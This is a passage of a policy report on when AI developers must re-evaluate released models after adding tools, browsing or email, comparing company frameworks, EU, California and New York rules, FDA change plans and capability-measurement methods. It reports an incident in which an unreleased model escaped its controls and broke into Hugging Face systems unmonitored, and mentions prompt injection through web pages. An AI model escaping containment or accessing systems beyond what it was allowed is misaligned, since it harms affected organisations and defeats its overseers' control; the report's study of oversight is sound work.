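None of the three triggers clearly requires a developer to recheck the claim that Model M follows its user's instructions rather than a stranger's. Prompt injection can succeed without bringing a model closer to a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. A developer that followed only its severe-risk framework could therefore add browsing without testing for prompt injection.

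### Where discretion enters

Each rule uses words that people can interpret differently, such as "plausible", "significant", "meaningful" and "materially". At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. But it can decide only the cases that reach it, and if a product team regards a new connection to customers' files as routine, the group may never consider it.

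When a case is covered, the group looks at the automated test results. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may be near a threshold. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. It then judges the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or a different form of release. The company's leaders, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, can reject the group's recommendations.

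That committee has intervened in some releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had asked for more data before final reviews on many other occasions. This suggests that the committee does more than approve what management proposes, but it does not show whether a new feature, as opposed to a new model, would reach the committee.

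The standard of acceptable risk can also change after launch. If another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own corresponding requirements. It would have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

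Google may likewise consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected. This is a defensible way to estimate how much harm one more model would add. But the same test result could then justify withholding a feature one month and releasing it the next, so whoever re-evaluates the feature needs to know which competing models the company considered.

### Judgement or fixed rules

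Google acknowledges that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The best argument for relying on judgement is that numerical triggers can measure the wrong thing. A rule based on the amount of additional training, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed, would not trigger a re-evaluation when a model is given access to a mailbox. It might also require expensive tests after a long round of training that only improved a model's Welsh.

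A numerical rule also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI gave this as a reason for changing its methods in 2025. Progress in reasoning had made it possible to unlock new abilities with less training, and the company was releasing models more often. It responded with automated tests that staff can run on every covered model, supported by occasional deeper studies. People with good information can adapt to changes like these faster than a written formula can be updated.

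The argument against relying on judgement is that the people judging may be wrong, and their employer wants to release the product. An incident in July 2026 shows how underestimating a model can leave it without a safeguard. During an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the controls separating it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

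The model was still in research and had not been released, but staff faced the same kind of decision because they had to estimate whether it was capable enough to need a precaution. They had apparently also misjudged what it could access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software components, so a list of its official tools would have been a poor guide to its access.

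Fixed rules do not have to be numerical. After the incident, OpenAI required a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also applied this monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. Constantin reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. Staff can establish whether the rule about tools applies without estimating how dangerous a particular task might be.

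The same approach would work for post-launch changes. A company could require a short review whenever a model gains a new type of input, a new tool, a longer permitted running time, memory between sessions or a new group of users. Specialists would still judge how much testing each change needs. This would require many reviews of harmless features, but a reviewer with a good list of the assumptions made at launch could finish most of them quickly. This seems better than asking a product team to decide whether its own feature is "significant".

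Scheduled reviews, such as OpenAI's six-monthly check and Anthropic's Risk Reports, are a useful addition because they can catch features that nobody thought important on their own. However, they are a poor substitute for a check before launch.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can compare a feature with a company's published rule but usually cannot see whether the company applied it. If no new report appears, the company may have considered the feature carefully and found it harmless, or it may not have considered it at all. A short public record of each decision, with the reason for not retesting, would show others which had happened.

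OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", including the tests it ran and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise them. Internally, it records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. Staff are therefore much more able than customers to discover that a feature was released without review.

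In April 2025 OpenAI said that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. It cited earlier examples, including Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, and deep research, which carries out long investigations online. Both products are defined largely by what a model can do with tools, so OpenAI has a precedent for publishing safety findings about features. But the promise refers to model releases, so it is unclear whether it covers a tool added to an older model.

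*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the independent 2025 assessment mentioned earlier, gave one company a low score for how well it explains its handling of enhancements made after training. The score is based on what the company has written down, and the company may do more in practice. But when a company keeps its decision about whether to re-evaluate secret, customers and regulators have little to rely on besides what it has written.

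Critics have also objected that the frameworks do not specify how good the evidence has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague". It finds the proposed measures against misuse sensible but "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The same problem arises when features are added. Even if everyone agrees that image input requires a new Safeguards Report, the framework sets no minimum success rate for the filter in that report.

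Companies also review their own compliance. Google checks at least once a year whether it has followed its framework. OpenAI assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least every twelve months and promises a plan to correct any failure to follow its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. An annual review can find a pattern of missed assessments, but by then customers may have used the unassessed features for most of a year.

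### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company linked its new safety measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin reported that OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

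The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to remain in force, since OpenAI linked to it on 1 September when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In that version, OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and that it would halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI described Astra's stronger safeguards in the September announcement, but it appears not to have updated the framework's general rules.

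Who does this work at OpenAI is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. This matters because a re-evaluation trigger needs staff who follow product changes, know the launch reports and can spend time on new tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

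OpenAI reviews a model when it moves from one stage to the next. A model that gains email access after its public release is already in the last stage, so the new feature would not trigger another review under this arrangement. OpenAI still monitors the model, investigates suspicious accounts and looks into any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. These measures may reveal a problem with the feature once people are using it. To check the feature before launching it, OpenAI would have to rely on the Preparedness Framework's rule about changed deployment conditions.

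OpenAI's reason for the internal review would also justify a similar review of features added after launch. When a model leaves the research environment, employees begin to use it with the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and before allowing the move it tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it. The model's weights may be the same before and after the move. A customer who connects a released model to a company's messages and code gives it similar access.

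## Deciding whether to re-evaluate: what the law requires

Laws are harder for a company to change or ignore than its own framework, which it can rewrite at any time and which outsiders usually cannot enforce. The EU, California and New York have each passed a law covering the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU's rules are the most detailed, and name access to new tools as a possible reason for a new assessment.

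### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

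The Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and signing is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, which its chairs expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Suppose Model M's developer has signed the Code. Before putting M on the market, the developer has to complete a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether each is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds protections and assesses the risk again. The developer then explains its decision in the Model Report.

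Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the report to state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification "would no longer hold". M's developer could base these conditions on the assumptions in its safety case, for example that M has no tools and that the biology filter can read everything users send. This requirement is the closest the EU rules come to requiring a list of launch assumptions. But the developer writes the conditions itself, and a vague one, such as "a material increase in capability", would give staff little to check a new feature against.

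After launch, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies in its framework. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If a test, monitoring or an incident reveals a problem, the company has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

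A trigger based on affordances would require a quick test whenever M gained a tool, and one based on inference compute would require the same test if the developer let M run for much longer. However, the Code offers these triggers only as examples. If the developer chose triggers based only on time and training compute, it could give M a browser without reaching any of them, and the AI Office would have to argue that the choice was inadequate.

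Measure 7.6 covers larger changes. The company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed under Measure 7.2 has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further training, "access to additional tools" or more inference compute.
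- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

These grounds cover gains in ability as well as gaps in safeguards. If M gained image input that its filter could not read, the developer would have to act on the first ground, provided its report had listed the filter's limits. The incident ground can also apply across companies, because the Code's definition of a similar model is not limited to a company's own products. If one company's email agent caused a serious incident, a competitor with a comparable agent might have to review its own report.

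The Code requires evaluators to test the model as it is expected to be used, including with the tools in any product the company is planning or considering. Good tests of a planned feature before launch can therefore reduce later work, as at OpenAI.

### When the company has to finish

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the update and the full assessment supporting it before it makes the change available. If the report needs updating for another reason, such as a new method of attack, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem.

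A full assessment need not repeat work that still applies. For M's browser, the developer could keep its security audit but would need new evidence for the cyber claim. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and usually requires independent outside evaluators. OpenAI launched dots 26 days after Astra, which is slightly less than 20 business days. It could still have complied by starting tests before Astra's release and reusing results that still applied. But a company on such a schedule has to plan a feature's assessment before it launches the model.

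The company does not need the AI Office's approval for the change. It sends the Office the updated report within five business days of approving the report internally, so customers may have the feature before officials have read anything. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately provide an interim report with its justification for accepting the risks.

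The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. A company can skip the update only if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment.

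The first exception is narrower than the version in OpenAI's framework, which exempts a model whose capabilities have not materially changed. If M gained access to email, its affordances would have changed even if its test scores had not, so the update would be due under the Code. The phrase "and/or" is unfortunate, because a company might argue that only one of the three needs to have stayed the same. But that reading would make the exception so wide that the deadline would hardly matter, and under the Code, signatories are to interpret its terms according to its purpose of assessing and reducing risk.

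To use the third exception, a company must compare the two models on benchmarks, foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen materially. For a version of M with a browser, equal scores would not be enough, because the company would still have to consider what someone could do with the browser.

### Is a new tool a change to the model?

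The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Code applies to models "and not AI systems", so a developer could argue that connecting M to a mailbox changes only the email assistant built on M, and that the Model Report therefore doesn't need updating.

The Code's text contradicts this. Its glossary counts "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. The passage that excludes systems also says the assessment should cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs. Measure 7.6 mentions additional tools and integration into systems. If M's own developer adds the mailbox, and this materially undermines the reasons for accepting M's risks, the better reading is that the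 developer must update the report.

The deadline is less clear. The duty to finish before release applies to "a deliberate change to a model". A company could argue that the mailbox is a new integration that changes only a system, which would let it update the report within a reasonable time after launch. The glossary weakens this argument too, because M with a mailbox is a version of M with different tools. But the Code does not expressly settle the point, and a regulator or court may eventually have to.

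The answer differs when a customer adds the tool. Suppose a travel company that has not signed the Code buys access to M and connects it to its booking system and its staff's email. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and connecting a tool uses none. M's developer still has to monitor how customers use M and update its report if it learns that their use has changed materially. But the developer made no deliberate change, so nobody has a duty under the Code to assess the connection before it is used.

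The Code also covers only systemic risks. It lists four that every signatory must consider: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, including risks to privacy and public mental health, but a risk counts only if it is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. As under OpenAI's framework, the theft of one user's emails would not qualify, but a weakness that let attackers take over an assistant with many millions of users might.

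### Reporting incidents

The Code also sets deadlines for telling the AI Office about serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, the time allowed depends on the harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
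| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. If a feature added after launch contributed, this analysis should identify it.

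The deadlines apply to the report and do not require the company to switch the feature off. However, under another part of the Code, a company that no longer considers a model's risks acceptable must take appropriate measures before proceeding, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was an early case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, states that OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but argues that companies may not have to report future incidents like it. A Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Both accounts could be accurate, because companies have five days to report a breach and can publish a post before notifying the AI Office.

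### The Code's legal force

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But regulators will treat a signatory that follows the Code as complying with the Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

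A company that has not signed the Code is still bound by the Act. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when assessing the methods that non-signatories use instead. A developer that gave its model email access without any assessment could not defend itself simply by saying that it never signed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a company to correct a problem. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act, so showing that a company departed from the Code would not be enough. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen,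 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

So far the Commission appears to have relied on requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent the first formal ones on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their extra duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

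The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received one after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research. This dispute matters less for post-launch changes, because the model is already on the market when customers receive the new feature.

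The publicly reported requests do not appear to concern a feature added after launch, so nobody yet knows how strictly the AI Office will interpret words such as "materially". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the office is enforcing rules whose central terms the companies partly define, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that officials could compare them without dictating them. Such a record could show which triggers for re-evaluation each company had chosen and which changes it had decided not to test.

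GovAI, a research organisation, found a related gap in biology, where companies have focused their evaluations on the standard public product and given less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, like the one through which Anthropic offers Claude Mythos.

The AI Office also needs enough skilled staff to question a company's reasoning. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. In the meantime, the office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a feature skipped its assessment can use the whistleblower channel to report it directly.

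### A separate rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but in its rules for high-risk AI systems. These are systems with certain sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting them on the market. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

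If a company sells a product that uses Model M to rank job applications, and later has M interview the applicants as well, it may need a new conformity assessment for that product, even if M's developer has changed nothing. If the developer instead gives M a browser that increases the risk of cyberattacks but doesn't affect the hiring product, the developer might have to update its Model Report, while the hiring company would have nothing new to assess.

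A business can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving an ordinary one a high-risk purpose. This partly closes the gap for tools that customers add, but only for the uses that the Act lists. The high-risk rules have reportedly been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act bans some features outright, such as those that make nude images of people without their consent, and no assessment would make adding them lawful.

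### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has further rules for "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The most relevant trigger is the release of a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at release. According to the National Law Review, the report must include the release date, the types of output, the intended uses and a way for users to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

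California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. The law does not specify how much change is substantial, so each developer decides, at least initially. One company could count any new tool as a substantial modification, and another could count only extensive retraining. If Model M's developer took the second approach, it could add browsing, image input and email without publishing a new report.

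The definition still has some force once the company has published it, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can seek that penalty. A precise definition is easier to enforce, which gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they may not publish even this partial definition.

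SB 53 is also mainly about disclosure. It does not require a developer to repeat particular tests when it adds a feature. A large developer has to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and that description may or may not cover new tools. The transparency report lists the model's types of output, so the list would change if M began to produce speech but not if it began to accept photographs.

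California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it would not normally cover an email assistant that leaked private messages. Large developers also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

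### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the first version imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law.

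As in California, the heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish frameworks and follow them. Because the two laws are so similar, developers will probably face the same uncertainty about which changes to a released model are substantial enough to require disclosure. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could try to resolve this uncertainty by specifying when a new tool or type of input requires a report. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives the office the power to make rules.

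New York also has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents: 72 hours, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written news article. Hochul's office gave the same figure when she signed the original bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

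Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress or a court could override them.

### Planned changes to medical devices

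Under US medical-device law, a manufacturer must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to an approved device, including its software. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

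The FDA's guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes precisely enough for someone to verify them. The second is a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the required performance and how the maker will deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

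For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new types of scanner and want to retrain the software for them. The plan could set out how many new scans the maker will collect, who will label them, and what share of bleeds the retrained software must detect. If the software falls short, the maker does not release the update. The FDA has judged the test before anyone knows the result, so the maker cannot lower the standard later to meet a launch date.

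A developer of general-purpose models could adopt much of this. Before launching Model M, it could write down that it plans to add a browser and commit to two tests: repeating the cyber exercises with the browser on, and attacking M with instructions hidden in web pages. It would release the browser only if M stayed below the apprentices' score and resisted a stated share of the attacks. For a small, familiar change, such as extending the context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the developer could probably specify the tests almost completely in advance. The Code already requires companies to tell the AI Office how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and what would undermine their justification, and a change plan would add the tests and pass marks.

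The idea of a fixed intended use would be much harder to apply to M. Software that reads brain scans has one job, so the FDA can tell when a change goes beyond it. People use M for homework, programming and medical questions, and giving it a mailbox may create uses that nobody listed. Tests of M would also be less conclusive than tests of brain-scan software, because attackers change their methods when a defence works. A pass mark set at launch could be too low by the time the feature was ready, so a plan for M would need an expiry date and a rule that testers use the best attacks known when the feature is released.

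There is also no regulator to approve the plan. The EU, California and New York receive or require reports on general-purpose models, but none of them authorises changes in advance as the FDA does. The AI Act comes closer in its rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, under which a change that the provider specified in the original conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. A general-purpose developer could still publish its plan at launch, so that outsiders could check whether it later ran the promised tests.

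### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: deliberate change | A change by the developer that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | Full assessment and updated report before release | AI Office, normally within 5 business days of the company's approval | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible restriction or recall |
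| EU Code: other grounds | For example, an incident, a new use by customers or better test methods | A reasonable time after the company becomes aware | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code: regular update | The model is among the company's most capable | Every six months, with three exceptions | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code: serious incident | Specified harm that the model led to | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | As above |
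| EU AI Act: high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Substantial modification | New conformity assessment before the modified system goes on the market | The provider itself or an outside assessment body, depending on the system | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53: modified model | A "substantially modified" version, as the large developer's framework defines it | Before or at release | The public, on the developer's website | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
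| California SB 53: incident | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | As above |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US medical devices | A significant change outside the authorised plan | New application before release | FDA | FDA enforcement, which can include seizure of the device |

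## Measuring how much ability a change adds

Many of these rules depend on whether a change has made a model materially more capable. To find out, a developer tests the model with and without the change and compares the results. A difference in software or time allowed between the two tests can be mistaken for a gain in ability, and a real gain can go unnoticed if the test is too short, too easy or too small.

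### Comparing before and after

Suppose Model M's developer wants to know how much a browser adds to M's skill at cyberattacks. The developer gives M the same 100 exercises with and without the browser, and keeps the instructions, number of attempts, token limit and marking program the same, so that the browser is the only difference.

The developer should use a version of M that rarely refuses, because otherwise a change that only reduces refusals would look like a gain in ability. Suppose M used to refuse 20 exercises, and a new scaffold divides them into harmless-looking steps. M will attempt all 20 and its score will probably rise. That would be a serious problem with M's safeguards, but M may be no more skilled than before. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends using consistent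 prompts and clearly distinguishing what a model cannot do from what it declines to do.

Both versions of M need equal care. If engineers spend a month tuning the prompts for the version with the browser and leave the prompts for the version without it alone, they will measure the effect of their own work along with the effect of the browser. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes a checklist that covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing gross failures, and reporting both negative and positive results.

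A model can also pass an exercise on one run and fail it on the next, so the developer has to report the uncertainty. Suppose M solves 30 of the 100 exercises without the browser and 38 with it. If the developer treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +21 percentage points, so the browser may have added nothing. Comparing the results exercise by exercise can narrow the interval. If M solved ten exercises only with the browser and two only without it, the interval runs from about +1 to +15 points. Running each exercise several times narrows it further, but cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of exercises.

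Scores often vary by a few points when nothing important has changed. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on a 198-question science test, depending on the prompt and the randomness setting. These differences were not statistically significant.

Someone also has to read the transcripts. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compared scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), and its scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR corrected the scores, used a language model to search for cheating, and checked the suspicious runs by hand. A browser makes cheating easier because an agent with web access may find the test's answers online, as Epoch AI notes. M's developer would have to block sites that contain the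 answers or risk mistaking copied answers for skill.

### Why one round of testing gives a lower bound

A model that passes an exercise can do it, but if it fails, the testers know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and token limit. Another method might have worked, and testers can't try every method.

*ReCreate* (2026) shows how much ability a test can miss when it uses only one scaffold. It compares five leading coding scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the same 300 software problems. Only 52 problems were solved by all five. The best scaffold failed on 37 problems that at least one other solved, so a tester using only that scaffold would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve them.

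Testers who want to know the most a model can do should run several scaffolds and take the best result, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues recommend in an analysis of scaffolds. They should put equal effort into testing before and after the change. The best of five scaffolds will usually outperform a single one even if the model is the same, so a developer that tried one scaffold at launch and five afterwards would overstate the gain.

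A tight token limit has a similar effect. AISI has a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for severe risks.

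### Compute-equivalent gain

If giving a model a browser adds eight points to its score on one test and a scaffold adds twelve on another, it is unclear which improvement is larger. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which the original model's training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement.

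Researchers calculate compute-equivalent gain by measuring the score of a model with the enhancement, then estimating how much training compute a similar model would need to reach that score without it. If the first model was trained with compute *C* and the second would need *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*. For example, if M scores 38% with a browser, and a similar model would need five times M's training compute to score 38% without one, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

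Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are some of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
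|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffold that explores several possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
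| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. They were also rough at the time, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they used may have reported tests on which each method did unusually well. A very high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller.

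Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later used the same unit to compare OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, with the earlier GPT-4o. On three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10.

The calculation is impossible for some post-launch changes. No amount of training lets a model without an email account send an email, so there is no *C′* to estimate. An outside assessor will also seldom have the scores and training compute of several similar models, which the calculation requires.

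### What scaffolds add to recent models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 research tasks that involved searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two added a separate planning stage, and one of them also had a reviewer. Starace published the hypotheses in advance and allowed three attempts at each task.

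On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. This excludes runs affected by a software fault; counting them as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for more capable models, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable one, Opus, gained the most on the harder tasks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a strong model will gain little from a better scaffold.

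METR, by contrast, did not find that Claude Code and Codex outperformed its own general-purpose scaffolds, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised those products for their models. It measured time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate their uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

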